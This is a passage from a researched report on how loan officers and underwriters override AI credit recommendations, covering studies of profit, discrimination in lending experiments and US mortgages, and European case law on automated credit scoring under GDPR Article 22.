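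Average profit was about 9% higher under the officers' terms than under the AI's, but the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. As a share of the amount borrowed, the average gain was only 0.21%. The company also had to offer 27% larger credit limits to earn the extra 9%, and the profit figures leave out the officers' pay. The officers may have added less than the comparison of averages suggests, even if the estimate of the AI's profit is right.

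### Estimating the AI's profit

The company never offered these borrowers the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate what those terms would have earned. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan in profit. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, Chen and colleagues assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the AI's terms and repaid it in the same pattern. They estimated that the AI's terms would have earned 3,491 yuan and credited the officer with the difference, 2,442 yuan.

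But the AI's limit would have covered everything this borrower drew. If the borrower had taken the same 100,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the profit under the AI's terms would have doubled to about 6,982 yuan. The officer's terms would then have cost the company about 1,049 yuan.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more. However, officers may give higher limits to applicants who say they need more money, in which case the limit isn't what makes them borrow more. The assumption matters because the officers' measured contribution depends heavily on loan size. The difference between the officer's amount and the AI's explains about 37% of the variation in that contribution, and adding the interest rate, the term and whether the AI had recommended refusal raises this to only 42%.

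The method also assumes that the risk of default would have been the same under the AI's terms, but a smaller loan might be easier to repay, and a higher interest rate might make a loan harder to repay. The assumption is least convincing for applicants the AI recommended refusing. For them, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but they base the repayments on the real borrower's.

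The calculation assumes that the imaginary replacement borrower is as reliable as the one the officer approved. If an officer approves an applicant against the AI's advice and the borrower stops paying halfway through, the replacement does too, so the result doesn't reflect the AI's success in spotting the risk. Nor does it reflect an officer's success in finding a reliable borrower whom the AI would have refused. The study is therefore much better evidence about the officers' choice of terms than about their choice of borrowers.

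Most of the results held when Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis of what affected the officers' contribution with only the 15,513 loans that didn't default. This check doesn't remove the problem, because it leaves out the loans that a good refusal would have prevented.

### Missing refusals and harm to borrowers

Chinese privacy law doesn't allow the company to keep records of refused applicants, so the data cover only approved loans. Chen and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the company told them that officers rarely refuse loans the AI has approved, so nearly all the missing applications are ones that both would refuse. That is a fair argument for a study of how officers' decisions differ from the AI's, but the data still can't show what share of the AI's mistakes officers catch. Officers overrode about 11,300 refusals, but we don't know how many other sound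 applicants both they and the AI turned away.

The study provides even less evidence about bad approvals. If officers almost never refuse a loan the AI has approved, the data can't show whether the AI approves very few loans that deserve refusal or the officers fail to stop them.

Profit is also a poor measure of harm to borrowers, because a borrower who repays under pressure can still count as a profitable customer. The company counts a loan as in default when a payment is more than ten days late. About 16% of the loans defaulted, but the company nearly always recovered the principal. Its staff call and visit late payers, may contact their relatives and business associates to shame them into paying, and go to court if that fails. Borrowers can't escape the debt through bankruptcy, because China has no personal bankruptcy.

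A lower interest rate helps the borrower but reduces the officer's measured contribution. The larger loans could have helped borrowers by letting their businesses grow, or harmed them by leaving them with too much debt.

### What helped and what hurt

Chen and colleagues also looked at when the officers' changes were most valuable to the company. They used the officers' written notes as evidence of soft information and the circumstances of each decision as evidence of personal ties, pressure, algorithm aversion and fatigue. The table shows the difference in the officers' contribution associated with each factor, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. If a borrower draws 100,000 yuan, a difference of +0.46 is worth 460 yuan to the company. The last two columns split the year at 1 July, when the company changed how it evaluated officers.

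| Factor | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
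| Borrower and officer share a home province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Application comes through staff in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision falls close to a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |
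| Decision falls in the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

These are fairly weak associations. The twelve factors, combined with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution.

#### Soft information

One officer noted that an applicant's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. An AI can detect the rising debt but may have no record of the reason, whereas an officer can ask the applicant. Explanations of lawsuits and odd cash flows were the only kind of soft information that stayed beneficial in all the alternative calculations, though sometimes only marginally. A lender could therefore get more from its interviews by telling officers which figures in the file look unusual.

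The notes don't prove that soft information caused the higher profit. Officers have to justify their decisions, so one who already wants to approve a larger loan may write a longer and more favourable note. Larger loans usually look more profitable under this method, which could by itself explain the link between soft information and profit. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under either limit, up to the AI's maximum, only two of the five kinds of soft information still had a significant benefit.

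*Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined a commercial bank where managers revise the risk rating that a scorecard gives each company. An algorithm predicted the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The managers are still needed, because the useful predictors included qualitative judgements, such as the quality of a company's management, that someone has to make first. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how well the algorithm predicts whether a company will repay.

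#### Personal ties and approval targets

Officers contributed less when they came from the same province as the borrower, even though this could have helped them learn more about the borrower. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers are more lenient with people from home, for example by charging them less. The company assigns applications at random, so whether an applicant gets an officer from the same province is partly luck, which makes other explanations less likely. However, the effect disappeared in an alternative model that predicted the officers' actual profit from the AI's estimated profit.

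Approval targets had a more consistent effect. The Chinese lender shows each officer's progress on a large screen in a meeting room, and officers contributed less when they were behind on approvals. Penda's managers also compared staff with their peers, but they did it to get staff to respond to warnings. The lender's comparison rewards officers for approving more loans, whether or not they have found a good reason to override the AI.

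Loan officers are also supposed to visit the staff who prepare applications, to check that they aren't hiding a borrower's problems. Visits to remote provinces take longer and may happen less often, which could explain why the officers contributed less there.

#### Algorithm aversion and fatigue

One officer told the researchers that officers with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model. The study does not measure this attitude directly, so it uses two indirect signs of algorithm aversion. One is that the borrower has loans from other lenders, which makes the case complicated and should favour the AI. The other is that the officer asks for documents the AI has already processed.

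Neither is convincing evidence of aversion. Even an officer who trusts the AI may find borrowers with several loans difficult to assess. Asking for a bank statement again could be a sensible check, and a professional who never looked at the original documents would be a poor safeguard. The effect of these requests was no longer significant once the analysis included all the factors together.

The evidence for fatigue is also indirect. Officers contributed less from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., when they approved the most loans, and on working days next to holidays. Tiredness is a plausible reason, but so is having less time for each case. These effects were small and disappeared in some alternative calculations.

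#### When loan quality began to count

Until July 2024, the company didn't explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began to give equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months.

After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses associated with shared home provinces and remote areas shrank. This is consistent with officers checking more carefully when a bad loan can reduce their pay. But the loss associated with being behind on approvals grew, perhaps because half of the evaluation still depended on the number of loans.

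The losses linked to algorithm aversion and busy hours also grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that once officers' pay depended more on how the loans turned out, they relied less on the AI and found the decisions more tiring. Making professionals more accountable for results can therefore encourage both useful checking and unnecessary overrides.

This evidence is limited because the new policy applied to every officer at once, so there was no comparison group. At about the same time, the company also separated its loan department from the department that finds new customers, which could have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The analysis compares how much each factor mattered in the two periods, but it does not show whether the officers' total contribution increased.

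### Suppliers with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on whether more freedom to depart from an AI's recommendation improves lending. It involved 428 suppliers that give trade credit, meaning they deliver goods and let the customer pay later. They all used a platform that predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit.

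In late November 2018, half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. The platform asked them to use it if they had their own information about the customer. Before then, the amount lent differed from the recommendation by about 51% on average in both groups. This gap grew by about 18 percentage points more for suppliers with the slider than for the control group. Total lending didn't change noticeably, so the suppliers were moving credit from some customers to others.

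Late payment fell by 13% more in the slider group over the next two months, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. This is better evidence than the Chinese study provides that professionals can improve on an AI's recommendation, because Costello and colleagues compared real payments in two randomly chosen groups and didn't have to estimate what the AI would have earned. But suppliers in the control group could also depart somewhat from the recommendation, so the experiment measures the value of extra discretion, not how the AI would have performed alone.

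The improvement came entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The two groups did about equally well on publicly traded companies and on private ones with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI already captures much of the public information about these customers, so a supplier's own knowledge adds little. This suggests that lenders with limited staff should concentrate human review on borrowers about whom the AI has little data. The average supplier in the experiment had more than 7,000 customers and could not have interviewed each one for 30 minutes.

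Extra discretion made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But the slider group's total orders grew by 68% more than the control group's, so these suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The increase is surprisingly large for suppliers that didn't expand their total lending, and the order data include customers' own projections. Even so, an override that leads to more late payments could be good business for a company that profits from selling the goods.

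The results cover only two months, and Costello and colleagues didn't register the customer groups in advance. In a separate machine-learning analysis, suppliers departed most from the recommendations for largely the same types of customer, so the pattern is less likely to be due to chance. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

### Human checks that raise interest rates

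The Chinese officers mostly lowered interest rates, but staff at LendingClub, an American company that connected borrowers with investors, raised them. LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification, in which a person reviewed the application after an algorithm had assessed it. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using the company's data from 2007 to 2020.

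Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the human adjustments helped predict defaults beyond what the algorithm's own rate predicted. For example, if the algorithm gave two borrowers the same rate and a reviewer raised the rate for one of them, that borrower was more likely to default.

The higher rate could itself have caused the default by making the loan harder to repay. To test this, Woo and colleagues studied rate changes caused by a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding, which were unrelated to individual borrowers' risk. They conclude that the reviewers' adjustments mostly reflected existing risk. This conclusion depends on the disruption having affected defaults only through interest rates, which is hard to guarantee if it also changed who applied for or received loans.

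Woo and colleagues believe that the reviewers had the same information as the algorithm and interpreted it differently. The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, by contrast, added nothing to the AI's predictions. LendingClub's reviewers may have been more skilled, or its algorithm may have left more room for improvement. Verification may also have given the reviewers information that the algorithm didn't have.

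Better predictions don't explain why rates rose on average. LendingClub chose borrowers for verification at random, so the verified group should have been no riskier than the others. If the algorithm's rates were right on average, accurate corrections would have raised some and lowered others by about the same amount. Either the algorithm's rates were generally too low or the reviewers were too cautious. Woo and colleagues think caution partly explains the increase.

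Incentives could explain why the reviewers and the Chinese officers moved rates in opposite directions. A reviewer who expects blame for a default but not for an overpriced loan has a reason to raise the rate. The Chinese officers had to meet approval targets and compete with other lenders, which gave them reasons to offer better terms.

The reviewers' adjustments gave LendingClub's investors useful information about risk. But a reliable borrower who happened to be in the verified group probably paid more than an identical borrower outside it, so the human check may have cost that client money.

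## Loan professionals and discriminatory recommendations

Woo and colleagues could check the LendingClub reviewers' adjustments against later defaults, but defaults don't reveal discrimination. A lender should reject a recommendation that counts an applicant's gender or nationality against them, however accurately it predicts repayment. To do that, the loan professional has to recognise why the applicant scored badly and override the AI even when following it would be more profitable.

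The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to prevent discriminatory outcomes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether oversight does this. Their experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources.

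### Choosing between two applicants

To get applicants whose behaviour they could measure, the researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. The participants also received a loan of 100 points, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to repay. They could keep everything, but on average repaid 108 points.

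Gaudeul and colleagues then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30% at each task. They used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which measured motivation and self-confidence using a questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

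The researchers first tried to correct the fair models with bias-reduction software, but it couldn't protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they left both out. Leaving them out doesn't guarantee that men and women get similar grades. If men earn more on average, a model that rewards high income will still tend to favour them.

In lending, the generic model was right 91.7% of the time and the fair model 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers didn't hold back a separate set of applicants for a final test. Still, gender and nationality seem to have helped the model predict repayment, at least among these applicants.

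Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, without AI, with the fair AI or with the generic AI. The AI graded each of an applicant's characteristics and gave the applicant an overall grade. Participants could see the generic AI's discrimination on the screen. In one example, it gave a man two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses for hers.

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told participants with the generic AI that its grades took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The researchers told participants with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate on these grounds. Both groups knew they were free to ignore the grades.

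Participants' pay depended on the performance of one of the applicants they chose. Human resources professionals earned four points for each sum the applicant solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points, and bankers earned whatever the applicant had repaid. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and bankers earned €4.40 on average. Participants earned nothing extra for treating applicants fairly, so anyone who overrode the generic AI to avoid discriminating could expect to lose a little money.

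### A small influence that always points the same way

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Without AI, they favoured women over men with similar characteristics, and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce the bias against them.

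EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, but the summary leaves out how little participants followed either AI. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

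Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

People who mostly ignored the advice still absorbed its bias. Suppose a banker chooses between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and the AI prefers the man in 800 of these pairs. The banker ignores the AI in 900 pairs and chooses the woman in 52% of them, or 468. In the other 100 pairs, the banker follows the AI and chooses the woman 20 times. In total, the banker chooses 488 women instead of the 520 expected without AI, so a slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men. Yet the banker agrees with the AI in only about 54% of pairs, barely more than by chance.

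To detect this bias, a bank would have to compare the applicants its staff choose with and without the AI, because override counts wouldn't reveal it.

Participants may also have adopted the bias without following the overall grade. The generic AI's display presented being male as an advantage, and a participant could accept that while rejecting the AI's choice of applicant. The fair AI's display listed gender as irrelevant, which may have prompted some participants to disregard gender. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the grades from the effect of these displays.

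#### Can a fair AI make a prejudice more effective?

Before making their choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices with or without AI, so the fair AI did not stop people from discriminating based on their own preferences.

Gaudeul and colleagues were also concerned that accurate, unbiased advice could make discrimination worse. In their example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, but a prejudiced manager hires the woman only if she is better by at least 2. Without AI, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire her. A perfectly accurate AI corrects that error, so the manager sees that the difference is only 1 and hires the man.

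The experiment found no sign of this, because participants' own preferences had about the same influence in all three conditions. However, it was a weak test, because the problem arises when a manager relies on the AI for everything except the prejudice, and these participants hardly relied on it.

### Loyalty to the employer

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals who had volunteered to discuss the experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

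This attitude would weaken human review in a bank that has bought an AI and told its staff to use it. A loan officer may notice that the system marks down foreign applicants and still assume the bank has approved it. The officer would then have to go against the bank to override the system.

The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They believed they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and softer qualities such as interview performance. That may be true, but an officer could also use this belief to justify an override that simply favours an applicant they like. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations review overrides for bias and check the final decisions as well as the AI. A bank that tests only the AI would miss any discrimination its staff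 add.

Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, and the experiment was very different from lending at a bank. Repayment was voluntary, so the gender differences the lending model learned are weak evidence about who repays a real loan. The overall grades in each pair differed by at most two levels, and participants might follow the AI more often when one applicant is clearly stronger. Participants also had no manager, no compliance department and no risk of a discrimination claim, any of which could make a real loan officer more careful.

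In one respect, oversight was more likely to work in the experiment than it would be in practice. About a third of the people who started failed questions about the instructions, and the researchers excluded them. Those who remained had understood the task and received an explicit warning about discrimination, which few lenders would give about their own software.

### Who decides on an American mortgage

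American mortgage lenders' automated underwriting systems are not allowed to use race, so the concern is instead that people add bias when they override the software. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined this with confidential government data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019.

The loan officer suggests a suitable type of loan and helps the applicant complete the forms, but does not make the final decision. The lender runs the application through an automated underwriting system, usually one from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which insures many loans to people with small down payments. The system checks the application against the programme's rules and estimates the risk of default from facts such as the applicant's debts, savings and record of late payments. It recommends acceptance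 only if the application passes both tests. It is not allowed to consider race, ethnicity or neighbourhood.

An underwriter then makes the decision. If the lender can't verify the applicant's income, or the house turns out to be worth less than expected, the underwriter may refuse an application that the system accepted. A good explanation for an old missed payment may persuade the underwriter to approve one that the system didn't accept.

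Many lenders also add stricter rules of their own, called overlays. They do this even when a government-backed body guarantees the loan, because they may have to buy it back or face a lawsuit if the borrower defaults. If the system accepts credit scores from 620 but the lender requires 660, for example, an underwriter who refuses an applicant with a score of 640 is applying company policy. The data don't distinguish this kind of override from one based on the underwriter's own judgement.

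### How often lenders overrode the system

Lenders refused about 7% of the applications that the system accepted and about 60% of those it didn't. They refused roughly 578,000 applications that the system had accepted, which made up more than 60% of all refusals, and approved roughly 227,000 that it had not.

These lenders mostly used their discretion to be stricter than the software, unlike the Chinese loan officers, who approved thousands of loans that the AI had recommended refusing. Here too, the data can't show how many of the refusals wrongly overrode the software.

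The table shows how outcomes differed by race and ethnicity. The last column shows how each group's refusals differed from those of white applicants after Bhutta and colleagues controlled for the system's recommendation and the financial information in their data.

| Applicants | Not accepted by the system | Refused by the lender | Lender overrode the system | Unexplained gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
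| White | 5% | 8% | 8% | |
| Black | 14% | 18% | 15% | 2.0 points |
| Hispanic | 7% | 11% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Asian | 5% | 10% | 8% | 1.4 points |

A system that ignores race can still produce very different results for racial groups because their finances differ. Black applicants' credit scores, for instance, were about 40 points lower on average than white applicants'.

Lenders refused Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than white applicants. When Bhutta and colleagues compared people who had received the same recommendation, the gap fell to 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when the people compared also had similar credit scores, incomes, debts and down payments and had applied to the same lender. With about 676,000 Black applicants, a 2-point gap amounts to roughly 13,500 additional refusals over two years.

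Lenders' overrides favoured white applicants whether or not the system had accepted the applicant. Among applicants it had accepted, lenders were 1.8 percentage points more likely to refuse a Black applicant than a comparable white one. Among those it had not accepted, they were 3.0 points more likely to do so. Hispanic and Asian applicants faced the same pattern.

### Bias or unrecorded risk

An unexplained gap isn't necessarily the result of discrimination. Underwriters see information that the data leave out, such as an applicant's savings and time in their job. If Black applicants have less in savings on average, a lender that applies the same savings rule to everyone will refuse a larger share of them, and the data won't show why.

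The automated systems provide a way to test for such differences. After controlling for the same financial information, they were still 1.5 percentage points less likely to accept Black applicants than white ones. Because the systems can't use race, they must have been using risk factors missing from the study's data. This supports the view that financial differences partly explain why lenders refused Black applicants more often. But for Hispanic and Asian applicants, the corresponding gap was close to zero, so the factors the systems use can't explain why lenders refused these groups more often.

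Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders by how strict each was with white applicants of similar recorded risk. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants. For Black applicants, the gap was 0.7 points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. Applicants at strict lenders did not appear to be riskier. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that tough rules about unrecorded risk explain at least part of the gap, and that the estimates of 1 to 2 points therefore overstate the role of discrimination.

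This is reasonable evidence, but bias could produce a similar pattern. Suppose every lender is 25% more likely to refuse a Black applicant than an otherwise identical white one. A lender that refuses 4% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that refuses 16% would have a gap of 4. Strict rules may also give underwriters more opportunities to decide who deserves an exception.

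The strict lenders' rules seemed to reduce risk. In a smaller comparison of 48 lenders, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell at least 60 days behind on payments in the first year, even among borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and down payments. This doesn't show whether the lower risk justified the harm to applicants whom lenders turned away, particularly when the government carries most of the credit risk.

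The gap for Black applicants was about 2 points larger at online lenders that automate more of the process. If prejudice in face-to-face meetings were the main cause of the gaps, they should be smaller at those lenders. Gaps were wider in areas with more racist internet searches, but so were the gaps in the automated systems' recommendations, which suggests applicants' finances also differed more in those areas.

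#### Discrimination before the underwriter's decision

An underwriter who treats every completed file alike can still pass on unequal treatment by the person who prepared it. When lenders gave reasons for the additional refusals of minority applicants, they often cited incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Some of these applicants may have had more complicated finances, while others may have received less help from their loan officer.

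A survey of mortgage borrowers lends some support to the second explanation. On average, 21% of borrowers reported having to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to report this than similar white borrowers. The survey covered only successful applicants, so it can't show how many others lost a loan this way. Bhutta and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Scott Frame and others, in which minority applicants were more likely to complete an application and get a mortgage when their loan officer also belonged to a minority. Loan officers can therefore affect the outcome even without the authority to decide it.

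Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that lenders understated minority applicants' incomes or discouraged them more often from applying. They also cite a study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, in which Alicia Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since then to better compliance with fair lending laws. Automated underwriting also spread during those years, but this comparison can't show how much it contributed.

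### The Markup's larger gap

In 2021, the news organisation The Markup published an analysis of 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which the government doesn't insure. Martinez's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* reports that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants as white applicants with similar finances. The figure was 1.4 for Latino applicants and 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants.

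The Markup's analysis took account of income, debts and down payment, among other factors. Lenders objected that it left out credit scores, which the government collects but doesn't publish. The analysis recorded which automated underwriting system the lender had used but not what the system had recommended.

Bhutta and colleagues' data support the objection about credit scores. In a broader sample that included applications without an automated recommendation, Black applicants faced a gap of 8.4 points when the researchers used only the kinds of information available before 2018. Adding credit scores reduced it to 5.0 points, and adding debts and down payments reduced it to 3.2.

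The two analyses look further apart than they are because one reports a ratio and the other a difference in percentage points. For the home-purchase loans most similar to The Markup's, Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained gap in refusal rates of 1.5 percentage points between Black and white applicants. Lenders refused about 5% of all applications, so they were roughly 1.3 times as likely to refuse a Black applicant as a comparable white one. Credit scores and other information missing from The Markup's data probably explain much of the difference between its ratio of 1.8 and this one, but a ratio of 1.3 is still a substantial disadvantage.

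Taking credit scores into account also narrows the question to whether the lender treated people with similar finances alike. A person who lost income because an employer discriminated against them may have missed payments, which lowered their credit score. A lender that treats this score like anyone else's can still pass on the effect of that discrimination.

Researchers still disagree about how much discrimination remains. In a 2023 paper, Marco Giacoletti and colleagues estimated that at least half of a 7-point gap between Black and white applicants reflected unequal treatment. They based this on how the timing of loan closings within each month differed by race. This method partly avoids the need to measure every risk, but they did not adjust the 7-point gap for credit scores, debts relative to income or down payments. In the version of the mortgage study published in the *Journal of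 Finance*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) still put the unexplained gap at 1 to 2 points and attribute at least part of it to unrecorded risk.

Language models could bring the bias back into the recommendation. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Donald Bowen and colleagues altered the race and credit score on real loan applications and asked the models for a decision. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications, so unrecorded risk can't explain the difference. The researchers also found that the disparities could be eliminated. An underwriter would be unlikely to notice them, since an applicant's file doesn't show what the model would have recommended for someone of another race. A lender could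 check for them by submitting the same test application twice with only the race changed.

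## When a professional's sign-off counts as a decision in law

An American mortgage underwriter signs the decision after software makes a recommendation. Under European data protection law, a company needs special grounds to leave a significant decision to software alone, so it can matter a great deal whether the person who signs has really decided. The leading case on this rule concerns a credit score.

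### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

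The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

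The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency only produces an automated score and the bank makes the decision to refuse a customer. Under that reading, Article 22 would hardly ever apply to a credit agency.

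The court read the law this broadly for a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because it had made no decision, and the bank would have to but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the question that a German court put to the CJEU. In its own reasoning, the CJEU refers to a score that plays "a determining role". It also took as given the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that every loan decision involving a SCHUFA score is automated, and the CJEU didn't examine what any loan officer had done with OQ's application. It did rule out a narrower argument, that a score escapes Article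 22 merely because somebody else formally makes the decision.

### What a bank has to show

The judgment contains no checklist for a loan officer's review. PayTechLaw's legal commentary *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* warns that a bank risks triggering Article 22 if it refuses everyone below a certain score. A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 should be able to show that it assessed the whole application and that the score played only a supporting role. PayTechLaw advises recording any human involvement and how much weight the score had compared with other criteria.

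Counting how often loan officers depart from the score would not be enough to show whether they are making the decisions. Suppose an officer refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. The officer might have clicked "refuse" 97 times and approved three acquaintances, or might have checked everyone's income and debts and found three sound borrowers. The override rate is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the bank needs to know what the officer looked at, whether they were free to approve the other 97, and why they approved those three.

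Article 22 also gives banks an incentive to override scores more often, whether or not the overrides are right, because that is the easiest way to show that a score isn't decisive. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, loan specialists would have done best by following the AI every time. A German bank whose officers did that would struggle to show that the score played only a supporting role, although its applicants might be better served. Article 22 protects people from being judged by software alone, but complying with it doesn't show that a bank's officers make more accurate decisions or catch errors.

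#### How the later rulings settled the burden of proof

A refused applicant can rarely see what happened inside the bank, so a lot depends on who has to prove that the score was decisive. German courts disagreed about this for almost three years. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court presumed that a company that pays for scores is guided by them, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. According to PayTechLaw, a regional court in Leipzig went further and required only an abstract risk that the score would determine the outcome. Higher courts required more proof. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the court held that a possibility of influence is not enough, and PayTechLaw reports that higher courts regularly dismissed claims for lack of specific evidence.

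Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden later ordered it to disclose more, including the weight of each criterion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that order on 21 October 2026 because nobody had established whether the scores had disadvantaged the four, Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports. The Federal Court agreed, however, that SCHUFA's explanation in 2023 had been inadequate.

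The Federal Court also made it much easier to prove that a score decided the outcome. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Evidence against this would mostly be in the bank's files, so SCHUFA now has its own reason to care whether its customers' loan officers do a real review and record it.

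*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a German commentary on the ruling, welcomes this presumption because banks and SCHUFA had long sent refused applicants back and forth between them. It objects that people must be refused before they can find out how the score works. That objection is right about the ruling but will soon matter less in Germany. Reuters reports that a new law will require SCHUFA to explain its calculations from 20 November 2026, whether or not the score has led to a refusal.

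Other rulings address what the explanation must contain. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* summarises a February 2025 CJEU decision that people whose credit is assessed automatically must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the assessment. That November, a court in Wiesbaden applied a similar standard in the case of an applicant whose loan application failed after SCHUFA scored them at 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA's generic description inadequate and required it to explain that particular score.

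#### Review before the decision or after it

A company can also accept that its decision is automated and rely on one of the exceptions. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part. It prohibited the credit agency, KSV1870, from scoring this customer for automated decisions without consent. But it accepted the supplier's own automated check as necessary for the contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for telling customers too little about it.

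For the client, this moves human review from before the decision to after it. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive does something similar for loans. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers have the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Under the directive's text, reproduced by Lawplayer, this includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. Borrowers can use this right without first proving that the score was decisive, which avoids the question that occupied the German courts.

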